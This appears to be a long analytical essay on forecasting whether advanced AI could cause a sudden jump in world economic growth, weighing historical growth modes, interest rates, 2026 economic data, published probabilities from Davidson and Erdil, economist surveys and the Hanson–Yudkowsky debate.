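Measuring time in doublings fits best, with the transitions spaced fairly evenly. But anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the data will tend to choose one that makes the spacing look even, and there are only two transitions. The 20% estimate also assumes that history consists of separate growth modes. Modelling history as a single accelerating curve gives a date instead, and the median date in Roodman's model was 2047.

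### Erdil's version of the doubling clock

In his Metaculus essay, Ege Erdil allows for the fact that nobody knows the true chance per doubling. He starts with a standard prior that assumes very little, updates it on past modes of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and then on the ten doublings industry has already had. He ran this as a simulation, but it has an exact solution. The chance that the present mode ends within x more doublings is

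1 − [26.4 / (26.4 + x)]²

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far. This gives 14% for two doublings, which is Erdil's own figure, and 19% for three, close to the simpler estimate. The chance reaches one-half after 11 doublings, or about 220 years at 20 years each. Erdil also gives a rougher estimate of 10% per doubling, which puts the median at seven doublings.

He also tried a distribution that allows for extremely long modes. In that version, the chance of a transition within three doublings falls to about 7%, and the median wait is about 175 doublings. Erdil prefers the first version because such long modes would probably break physical limits. He is right about 175 doublings, after which output would equal several hundred present-day world economies for every atom in the earth. Still, people who agree to measure time in doublings of the economy can differ threefold on the chance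 of a transition this century.

### Whether a jump is overdue

In the three-mode fit, industry has already lasted more doublings than either hunting or farming. The next jump could be overdue if a mode ends when the economy reaches a certain size. But if the chance of a jump is the same in every doubling, a long wait doesn't make one more likely, and it lowers the estimate of that chance. Two transitions in the 16.5 doublings before industry give an estimate of 12% per doubling, and ten more doublings without a transition lower it to about 7%.

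The number of industrial doublings is also uncertain. Hanson's output series includes De Long's extra quadrupling for new and better goods, which adds two doublings. Without it, industry has had eight or nine, about as many as the earlier modes. In the four-term fit, industry has had fewer than eight, and animal brains went through 16. At most, this suggests that a transition in the next few doublings would be consistent with the past.

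### Dates for advanced AI

In 2000, Hanson noted that several observers expected computers to replace most human labour, possibly around the mid-2020s, when a desktop machine would match the brain's raw computing power. As of the mid-2020s, people still do most of the work.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) collects later forecasts. Ajeya Cotra estimated how many computations a brain performs and projected when computers would match it. Her median date for AI as important as the Industrial Revolution was 2050 in her 2020 work and 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2043. Two surveys of AI researchers, published in 2018 and 2022, gave medians around 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. In another survey, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, but the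 answers depended on the wording of the question.

Those forecasts are at least three years old, and some people close to the technology now expect it much sooner. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, the economist describes people in San Francisco moving tens of billions of dollars because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution is coming soon. He thinks a boom like the late 1990s one is quite plausible in the next few years, and a much larger acceleration is possible in the long run.

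Erdil thought the state of AI was most consistent with a transition two to five doublings away, or roughly 40 to 100 years. He argued that history suggests a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, and that raising this to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it is not. He saw no evidence that strong when he wrote. This is a good test, but AI has improved a great deal since Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts, and a reader who applies it today could reasonably get a different answer.

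### From capable AI to faster growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Two people who agree on when advanced AI will arrive can therefore still give dates for a growth jump that are decades apart.

Part of the lag is the time it takes to build enough machines. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for 2023 is enough computing hardware for 100 million human-equivalent workers. Reaching a workforce of about 3.5 billion would take just over five doublings, or about five years if hardware doubles every year and ten if it doubles every two. There will be more hardware by the time advanced AI arrives, which shortens the wait, but robots would start from a much smaller base.

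Slow adoption could stretch the lag to 30 to 40 years, the longest that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. If AI's first large economic effects came in 2040, growth could be unmistakably fast by 2045 or still be building up in the 2070s.

Some of AI's effect on output comes before the technology works. A data centre counts as output in the year a company builds it, even if the AI it runs never replaces any workers. An early rise in growth may therefore reflect investors' expectations rather than what AI can do.

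### Growth and productivity in late 2026

World output is still growing by 3 to 4% a year. Growth in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has picked up lately, but not by an unusual amount. US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, up from 2.2% in the second. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics attributes the growth to "the rampant AI boom" and a stronger economy elsewhere. He expects growth to depend increasingly on capital spending, driven by AI and defence.

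Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure by 0.9 percentage points, to 4.3%. That revision is several times as large as the first rise in growth in Hanson's simulated transition, from about 3% to 3.2%. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026) reports that it rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second and was back at 0.2% by the fourth. One strong quarter is therefore very weak evidence that a jump has begun.

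Productivity is a better guide because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more hours. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. In manufacturing, which would have to make the machines needed for a jump in growth, productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

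AI revenue is growing faster than any national economy ever has. Halperin notes that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold last year. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source quoted by Reuters. That is only about 0.06% of the roughly $111 trillion world economy.

### What interest rates say about timing

People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have little reason to save for then, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either belief makes lenders scarcer and pushes up interest rates. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to read the bond market as a forecast of advanced AI. Their formula is the savers' rule used earlier:

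r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience (which now includes the chance of death), g is expected growth, and σ is people's reluctance to postpone consumption. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Actual rates are far below that. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.75% when Halperin checked it in March 2026. The 2026 rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either advanced AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong.

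The formula assumes that people know what growth will be, and uncertainty weakens the argument more than the jump from 3% to 31% suggests. Suppose there is a probability p that, when a bond matures, people will be either dead or so rich that its payment is worth nothing to them. The bond's price then falls by the fraction p, which raises the yearly return on a bond lasting T years by −ln(1 − p)/T. This is the most that such a chance can add, because the payment would still be worth something if growth jumped shortly before the bond matured.

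| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Most it adds to a 10-year rate | Most it adds to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors gave even odds to a jump within ten years, ten-year interest rates would be much higher than any seen recently. But a one-in-five chance within thirty years would add at most 0.7 points, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of an early jump, but not that they think one unlikely by mid-century. Halperin similarly says that rates rule out the extreme scenario on a short horizon, but that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

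### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The formula treats everyone as one average saver. A model by the economist Caleb Maresca instead includes different kinds of household, and in it growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen because, as Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), good news about AI can shift wealth to people who own risky assets, leaving the people who set the price of safe bonds with worse prospects.

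Chow and colleagues had answered a simpler version of this objection by arguing that richer investors have more influence on prices, and that growth above 30% would have to benefit the whole economy. That reply is plausible for explosive growth, but given Maresca's result, we can't safely infer from low interest rates that investors don't expect 10% growth.

Another post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mainly made existing goods cheaper, people would have less reason to save. But if it brought expensive new treatments that added decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford them.

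Bond yields have also tended to fall after AI news, though the simple theory predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

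Under the simple theory, these releases must have led investors to expect slower consumption growth, or a lower chance of either utopia or extinction. Neither is a natural response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including the one in Maresca's model, heavier saving by the wealthy people who gain from AI, and a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell which is right. If faster AI progress can lower interest rates, low rates are weaker evidence that the jump in growth is far off.

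The rise in interest rates since 2022 is also weak evidence about AI. Halperin thinks the fight against inflation is probably the main cause. Companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and he cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Since his interview, inflation has reached 3.6%, and in September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026).

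Markets could also be wrong. Chow and his co-authors estimated that, if they were, investors could easily make $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone by betting that real rates would rise. The bet has paid off so far. When the real rate rises from 1.6% to 2.75%, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end loses almost 30% of its value. But someone who had expected only inflation and higher official rates would have made the same money.

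### Which signs would come first

The first sign of a jump should be heavy investment in AI, because firms have to build machines before the machines can replace workers. Interest rates could move at about the same time, since they depend on expectations. AI revenue should rise next, followed by productivity and capital's share of income. Physical production and world output would rise last.

| Sign | Latest reading | Present? |
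|---|---|---|
| Heavy investment in AI | A main driver of American growth in late 2026 | Yes |
| High long-term real interest rates | 2.75% in March 2026, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022 | Slightly, with other causes |
| An AI industry growing far faster than the economy | Anthropic's revenue up about tenfold in a year | Yes, but still tiny |
| Income moving from workers to owners of capital | American workers' share of output at 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes, though the shift began long before today's AI |
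| Faster productivity growth | 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% | Slightly |
| Factories needing far fewer workers | American manufacturing productivity growing at 0.3% a year | No |
| World growth far above normal | 3 to 4% a year | No |

The signs seen so far would look much the same before an ordinary investment boom, including one that ended badly. Even world growth of 6% would not prove that AI was responsible. Erdil notes that sweeping economic reforms or a boom across most poor countries could also produce it. Long-term real interest rates above 5% would be stronger evidence, since Chow and his co-authors found none that high in their data.

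We may be able to tell sooner from AI revenue. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach about 6% of today's world output by mid-2028 and more than half of it a year later. Well before then, either the company's growth will have slowed sharply or world output will have started to grow faster. Hanson says fast-growing activities almost always slow sharply.

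## What probabilities have been given

Published probabilities of a sudden rise in growth are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Most are about explosive growth, which could arrive gradually. Some apply only if someone builds advanced AI, and the best-known number from economists is about AI progress rather than growth.

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, from past growth modes | The present growth mode ends within two more doublings of output, or about 40 years | 14% |
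| Davidson, as a minimum | World output grows by more than 30% a year at some point this century | At least 10% |
| Davidson, as a best guess | Output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100 | About 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output grows by more than 30% a year by 2100, if AI can broadly replace human labour | About 50% |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 | 14% |

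Only the first row is about anything like a growth jump, and its estimate is based on two past transitions. It matches the last row only by coincidence.

### From at least 10% to about 30%

Davidson got his 10% by multiplying two probabilities. He gave a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. Both are minimums, so 10% is also a minimum, and quoting it as his forecast understates his view. In an appendix he gives a best guess of about 30%, adding that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%.

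He built the best guess in smaller steps. First he chose the least capable AI that he thought would be enough to cause the jump in growth, a "virtual worker" that can do anything a first-rate remote worker could do. He expected such AI to produce good robots quickly. He then set a deadline of 2080, which leaves two decades for growth to build up before 2100, and averaged three kinds of evidence about whether such AI would exist by then.

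| Evidence | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's work on the computing needed, as Davidson judged it | 50% | 0.7 |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's comparison with past technologies | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44%, which he rounded to 45%.

Next came the economics. Davidson had 80% confidence in theories in which new ideas drive growth, and these imply that a virtual worker would cause explosive growth. He raised the figure to 90% because several rival theories have the same implication, then cut it back to 80% because nobody has tested any of them in a world where machines can replace all workers. Finally, he allowed a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would get in the way. The result is

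45% × 80% × 75% = 27%

He also gave explosive growth a 2% chance if no virtual worker arrives, which brings the total to 28%.

The economic steps come to 60%. Davidson said he would have picked about 75% if he had judged that part directly, which would raise the total to roughly 34%. His choice of evidence about AI changes the total much more. It would be 42% using Cotra's own best guess of 70% by 2080, and about 10% using only Davidson's comparison to past technologies.

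The AI estimate is also the most out of date, since Davidson made it in 2021 and by 2023 his own model had a median date of 2043 for advanced AI. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but now gives a virtual worker an 80% chance by 2080 would put explosive growth at about 48%, and even someone certain that the AI will arrive would put it no higher than 60%.

Davidson thought a slowdown was at least as likely as an explosion. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter account of his work, gives a chance of at least 25% that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so, growing about 1.4% a year. His appendix gives a 40% chance that output per person grows by less than 1.5% a year for the rest of the century, and a 25% chance that growth stays between 1.5% and 5%. The theory behind the explosion also predicts a slowdown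 if neither people nor machines supply the extra researchers that progress needs.

### Why Erdil and Besiroglu's odds look so much higher

Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are five times Davidson's 10%, mostly because the two figures rest on different assumptions. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu's odds assume that someone develops AI able to substitute broadly for human labour. Under the same assumption, Davidson gives more than a third as a minimum, 60% when he builds the number up in steps, and 75% when he judges it directly. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore slightly more cautious than he is on the economics alone. Multiplying their 50% by his 45% chance that the AI arrives in time gives about 22%.

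They also treat bottlenecks differently. Erdil and Besiroglu judged nine objections separately, while Davidson gave unforeseen bottlenecks a single 25% probability and said he had done very little research on them. The two approaches give fairly similar estimates, but this is only slightly reassuring because both rely on much the same growth models.

Davidson's best guess also covers a narrower event. Output per person must grow by over 30% a year for more than ten years, which multiplies it about 14-fold. A five-year boom ended by a shortage of land or energy would count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition but not under Davidson's.

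### A probability from past growth alone

Davidson also worked out what the historical record would imply without any assumption about AI. He started from Roodman's model of accelerating growth, in which the slow growth of recent decades is a run of bad luck and growth rapidly returns to the old curve. That model predicts that the first year of explosive growth will be around 2043. Davidson's version starts from today's growth rate instead. Each time output rises 1.6-fold, the model draws at random from the changes in the growth rate that accompanied similar rises in the past, with a higher probability of drawing recent changes.

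A calculation by Davidson gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson didn't take the exact numbers seriously, but he found that under a wide range of settings the median date moves several decades later and early explosive growth remains possible.

The median is easy to check by hand. In the past, growth rates rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. If growth starts at 3% and follows this rule, it passes 30% after seven doublings, or about 75 years. Growth that fast is explosive, but the acceleration, as in most versions of the accelerating curve, is far too slow to count as a growth jump.

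### What economists say when asked

Economists' long-run forecasts give little probability to explosive growth. Davidson discusses a 2018 survey by Christensen in which experts forecast the average growth of world output per person up to 2100. Their combined forecast was about 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and no expert gave a 10% chance or higher to an average above 6%.

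A decade of 30% growth, with 2% growth in every other year, would raise the century's average to about 5%. The chance of an average that high is below 1% under the bell curve that fits the experts' answers. Davidson points out that the experts saw growth data only for the twentieth century, were not prompted to think about advanced AI, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

Karger and colleagues fixed the second of these problems by describing AI progress in detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, known as superforecasters, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. They asked about the growth of the American economy under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

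- **Slow:** AI helps with literature reviews and does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

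An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person is today. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to advanced AI as defined here, although respondents could assume that laws or habits would delay its use. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Half gave the rapid scenario 10% or less.

The growth forecasts below are medians for five-year averages.

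| Group | Overall forecast, 2025–29 | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 | Typical 80% range for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

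For the rapid scenario, the paper's abstract gives growth of around 4% for "experts", while the summary that Karger and colleagues published gives 3.5%. The 3.5% figure is the economists' median for the late 2040s. The 4% figure probably combines the economists with the AI experts, whose median was 5.3%.

A rise in annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% would make the American economy 25% bigger by 2050 than in the overall forecast. But 3.5% is still below the average of about 4% a year during the post-war boom, from 1951 to 1973, and far below 30%.

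### How much room the forecasts leave for explosive growth

The ranges in the table describe a typical respondent, because Karger and colleagues took the median of everyone's low estimates and the median of everyone's high ones. These medians hide extreme views. When they combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, the 90th percentile for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 8.4% rather than 7%. For the AI experts it was 10%, which is where the analysis cut off higher values.

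So even if AI progress is rapid, economists as a group give less than a 10% chance to growth above 10%. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives a less than 1.4% chance of both. The total chance of such growth is somewhat higher, because AI could also reach the rapid level after 2030.

These tails are less informative than they look. Karger and colleagues asked only for a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 10% chance of growth falling below the low one and a 10% chance of it exceeding the high one, then fitted a bell curve to the answers. An economist who thinks 3% growth likely but sees a 5% chance of 40% growth could have given the same three answers as one who considers 40% impossible. Christensen's survey has the same weakness. Both surveys are good evidence that economists don't expect explosive growth, but they can't show whether economists put its chance at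 0.1% or 5%.

The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but nobody knows how the 97% who didn't complete the survey would have answered.

### Why such capable AI would add only one point

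In their written explanations, economists most often said new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. According to Karger and colleagues, economists also mentioned ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Several said no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others thought people might leave the workforce in large numbers, or that AI could cause unrest or war.

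Slow adoption explains the 2025–29 forecast very well but the 2045–49 forecast less well. In the rapid scenario, firms would by then have had 15 to 20 years to adopt machines as cheap and reliable as people, yet the economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. They may expect adoption to take longer than that, or think other limits will hold growth down. Some may also have expected a boom in between, since the survey didn't cover growth from 2030 to 2045.

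The economists' other answers suggest that they expect people to keep doing much of the work. Karger and colleagues found that, under rapid AI progress, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62% today, and workers to receive 45% of output, compared with 55%. In the models that produce explosive growth, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. The economists' forecasts are consistent with one another, but they describe a world in which AI has not replaced most workers even though it could.

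A reader of the published summary objected that economists treat AI as a way to make existing work more productive. The reader argued that fleets of robots would also remove the need for building layouts, shift schedules and layers of management that exist only because workers are human. Binder makes a similar point about factories redesigned for cheap robot labour. The criticism is fair for forecasts based on how firms adopted earlier technology, but a company still has to build the new factory before it can close the old one.

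Karger and colleagues caution that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth figures displayed prominently in the survey, and that even the rapid scenario may be less extreme than what some people in the industry expect.

Most of the respondents who forecast the fastest growth expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything else. Some doubted that American output would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, since it is unclear whether it would include production in space.

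### Whether the argument is about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues split up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 80% was each economist's own uncertainty, 16% was disagreement over how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% was disagreement over how likely each scenario was. They concluded that, at least among economists, Cunningham was wrong to write in 2025 that people disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

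The result is partly built into the sample, since people who agree that AI will have small effects can't disagree much about how it will change growth. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a 6.7% to 20% chance, and rapid progress raises growth by about one percentage point, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points.

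Karger and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which rapid progress raises growth to 6% or 8%. In that example, differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variation. If the survey had included many people who expect 30% growth from advanced AI, beliefs about AI would have mattered far more. But the survey undermines the idea that economists would forecast explosive growth if they took AI seriously.

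A second survey supports this. In February 2026, another panel answered a shortened version of the first survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the earlier figure, but the growth forecasts were nearly the same.

### Growth may already have peaked

Magnus Vinding argues that the fastest economic growth in history may already have happened. World output grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1960s but has mostly grown by closer to 3% since 1980. Because physical limits must slow growth eventually, he thinks the slowdown may already have started.

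Falling population growth accounts for about half of the decline and is unlikely to reverse. Vinding is therefore probably right if advanced AI isn't developed. Davidson largely agrees, giving a 65% chance that growth slows and only a 2% chance that it explodes if no virtual worker arrives. They disagree about whether machines could make up for slower population growth.

Sixty years of slower growth is also weak evidence that growth has peaked for good. Davidson notes that growth seems to have increased between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, then slowed for a thousand years before rising far above its earlier rate. Vinding's argument would have led to the wrong conclusion in the year 900, even though the slowdown had by then lasted for centuries.

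### From explosive growth to a growth jump

Forecasting platforms also have the problem of mismatched events. Metaculus has hosted a question based on Christiano's test of whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. A high probability of "yes" would not mean that a growth jump is unlikely, because "yes" corresponds to a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, which can still be a jump. It also would not mean that fast growth is likely, because the question concerns only which doubling comes first.

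In markets that pay in money, traders also have little reason to push the price of a bet on explosive growth up to the true probability, because the winner collects in a world where nearly everyone is rich, or possibly after a catastrophe.

To turn a probability of explosive growth into a probability of a growth jump, we need one more factor, the chance that the transition is quick enough, which at today's pace means under about 20 years. The calculation is

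chance of a jump = chance that advanced AI arrives in time × chance of explosive growth given such AI × chance that the transition takes under 20 years given explosive growth

All the inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Case | Advanced AI in time | Explosive growth, given the AI | Transition under 20 years, given explosive growth | Growth jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40% | 33% | 30% | 4% |
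| Middle | 70% | 50% | 60% | 21% |
| Confident | 90% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

In the middle case, the chance of explosive growth is 35%, and the extra factor lowers it to 21%.

The published estimates don't help much with the third factor. Davidson allowed two decades for growth to build up after a virtual worker arrives, though he thought a few years was more likely. If it takes only a few years, the factor should be high, unless partial automation had already been raising growth for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the gap between AI's first large effects and full automation could plausibly be as long as 30 to 40 years, which would make the factor low. The path in Davidson's historical model takes about 75 years, which would put the factor close to zero.

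This factor assumes that explosive growth has happened, and it is easy to set it too low by forgetting that. Suppose that, if advanced AI arrives, explosive growth has a 50% chance and a quick transition to it has a 40% chance. Four in five of the explosive cases are then quick, so the right factor is 80%, and 50% times 80% gives the correct overall chance of 40%. Using 40% as the factor would give 20%, half the correct answer. Cheap general-purpose robots would make explosive growth more likely and the transition faster, so the two chances should rise together.

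The estimate also needs a small upward correction for growth jumps that fall short of explosive growth. One example is growth that rises from 3% to 20% within ten years and stays there, a speed-up factor of about 6. In the middle case, there is a 35% probability that AI arrives but growth stays below 30%. If a tenth of those outcomes included such a rise, the probability of a growth jump would increase by 3.5 percentage points, to about 25%.

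## Defending an estimate that rests on two or three past cases

Anyone who estimates the next growth jump from past ones has only two economic cases, the shifts to farming and to industry. Robin Hanson adds a third, the evolution of animal brains. The first question is whether AI belongs in the same group as these cases, which Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in 2008.

### Are farming and industry similar enough to AI?

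Hanson's blog post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) distinguishes two ways of forecasting. An inside view works from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan and its obstacles. An outside view works from the record of similar cases, which forecasters call the reference class. People planning a project tend to estimate how long it would take if everything went perfectly, and they usually do better by asking how long similar projects took. Hanson thought most people who wrote about advanced AI were making the same mistake as these planners, because they reasoned through many details and forgot how quickly errors add up.

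His own reference class had four members: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He based the week-to-month doubling time discussed earlier on these. He also expected people to make excuses for treating AI as an exception, as they had for dotcom companies.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the argument that followed. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems like software projects, which resemble many earlier ones and go wrong in similar ways. He rejected it where the underlying causes are new because, he said, people only end up arguing about which past events are similar. He preferred to reason loosely about causes and draw a conclusion only when the support was heavily on one side.

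His example was Moore's law, a trend that human engineers produced. He would expect progress to speed up if minds that thought a million times as fast took over the work, and he did not count decades of data on human engineers as evidence against this. He likewise asked why the transitions between growth modes had happened, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI was the origin of life, which no one could have predicted by extending earlier trends.

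Hanson replied that forecasters always have to ignore some details, and that the skill is in choosing which ones. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to find out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Neither set of features is more fundamental, so the choice depends on the question. For a sudden speed-up in growth, he trusted the concepts economists use to study innovation, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on other growing systems.

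Yudkowsky then asked how anyone knows which features matter. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very awkward to carry. People see this by picturing the pin going into the kit, so they are already reasoning about causes when they choose what to compare.

Yudkowsky was right about this, so calling a forecast an outside view doesn't protect it from arguments about causes. But his own method produces no number to replace Hanson's. He admitted that he could predict a speedup, but not that a doubling time would halve. The alternative to using Hanson's cases to estimate the size of a jump is a more detailed inside view, such as Binder's calculation of how fast automated factories could copy themselves.

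Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed less than their argument suggests. Hanson wrote that they seemed to agree that long-term trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue roughly as before, Hanson put the chance of such a failure at between a quarter and a half.

### A pattern from a few chosen cases

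In his 2017 post *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong argues that Hanson's pattern could easily be a coincidence, because the series has very few points and Hanson chose them. Historians also have decent separate explanations for the farming and industrial revolutions, which makes a single cause behind both less likely. Armstrong accepts that some trends are so strong that they probably have an explanation even if nobody has found it. He includes Moore's law among these, because it lasted for decades and survived several changes in chip technology.

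A rough calculation shows how easily two speed-ups could be similar in size by chance. We can measure each speed-up in doublings of the growth rate, so an eightfold speed-up counts as three doublings. In Hanson's three-mode fit, growth sped up by 7.9 doublings in the shift to farming and by 7.2 in the shift to industry. If any value from 1 to 11 doublings (2-fold to about 2,000-fold) had been equally likely, two random speed-ups would be within 0.7 doublings of each other about one time in seven.

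The shift from brain growth to hunting comes to 7.3 doublings, and three random values would fall within 0.7 doublings of one another only about one time in 70. That match looks more impressive, but its significance depends on how many patterns someone could have looked for. Someone who tried ten unrelated ways of choosing eras and measuring growth would have a 13% chance of finding at least one match that close. Hanson also published an alternative, the four-term fit, whose speed-ups are far less alike.

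A reader of Armstrong's post doubted that the transitions were unrelated. Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests that they may all have come from changes in how innovations spread, perhaps because denser populations allowed more specialisation. Armstrong asked in reply whether finding a trove of new documents about the Industrial Revolution would change our view of how farming began, or of future technology. The reader thought that a large enough trove might. Armstrong allowed that the transitions could share features, but he didn't think this justified applying a mathematical pattern from one to the next.

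He had proposed a similar test in an earlier post, *Non-causal models*, checking how a forecast would change if the past had been different. If epidemics had made the hunting population grow half as fast, the shift to farming would have been a speed-up of 8.9 doublings. Hanson's method would then forecast a faster AI economy, even though robots and factories would be the same, so its forecast depends partly on something irrelevant to AI growth.

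### What the numbers allow

Even if the past cases do belong with AI, there are so few of them that the range of plausible speed-ups is very wide. A predictive interval shows how wide. It is a range that should contain the next case with a stated probability, given the cases so far. Hanson published no such intervals for his speed-ups, so the ones below are new calculations from his rounded figures. They assume that speed-ups, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve, and that every case is an independent draw from it. The formula is

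mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The square root allows for both the next case's difference from the average and the uncertainty in the average itself. The multiplier t allows for error in s. For a 95% interval, t is 1.96 with a great many cases, 3.18 with four, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two.

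For the shifts to farming and industry, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The mean of 7.9 and 7.2 is 7.55.
2. Each value is 0.35 from the mean. Squaring both distances, adding them, dividing by n − 1 (which is 1) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.49.
3. Multiplying by √1.5 gives 0.61.
4. Multiplying by 12.7 gives 7.7.
5. The interval runs from 7.55 − 7.7 to 7.55 + 7.7, or from −0.15 to 15.25 doublings.

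Raising 2 to those powers gives speed-up factors from 0.9, which is no speed-up, to about 40,000. For the middle half of the distribution, t is only 1, so the range narrows to about 120 to 290.

| Past speed-ups, in doublings | Middle half | 95% interval | New doubling time, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry (7.9, 7.2) | 120 to 290 times | None to 40,000 times | 7 years to 1.4 hours |
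| The same, plus brains to hunting (7.3) | 140 to 230 times | 50 to 650 times | 7 weeks to 3.5 days |
| Four-term fit (7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9) | 7 to 210 times | A 30-fold slowdown to nearly 50,000 times | 480 years to 2.8 hours |

The doubling times in the first two rows start from the 6.3 years of the three-mode fit, and those in the last row start from 15 years.

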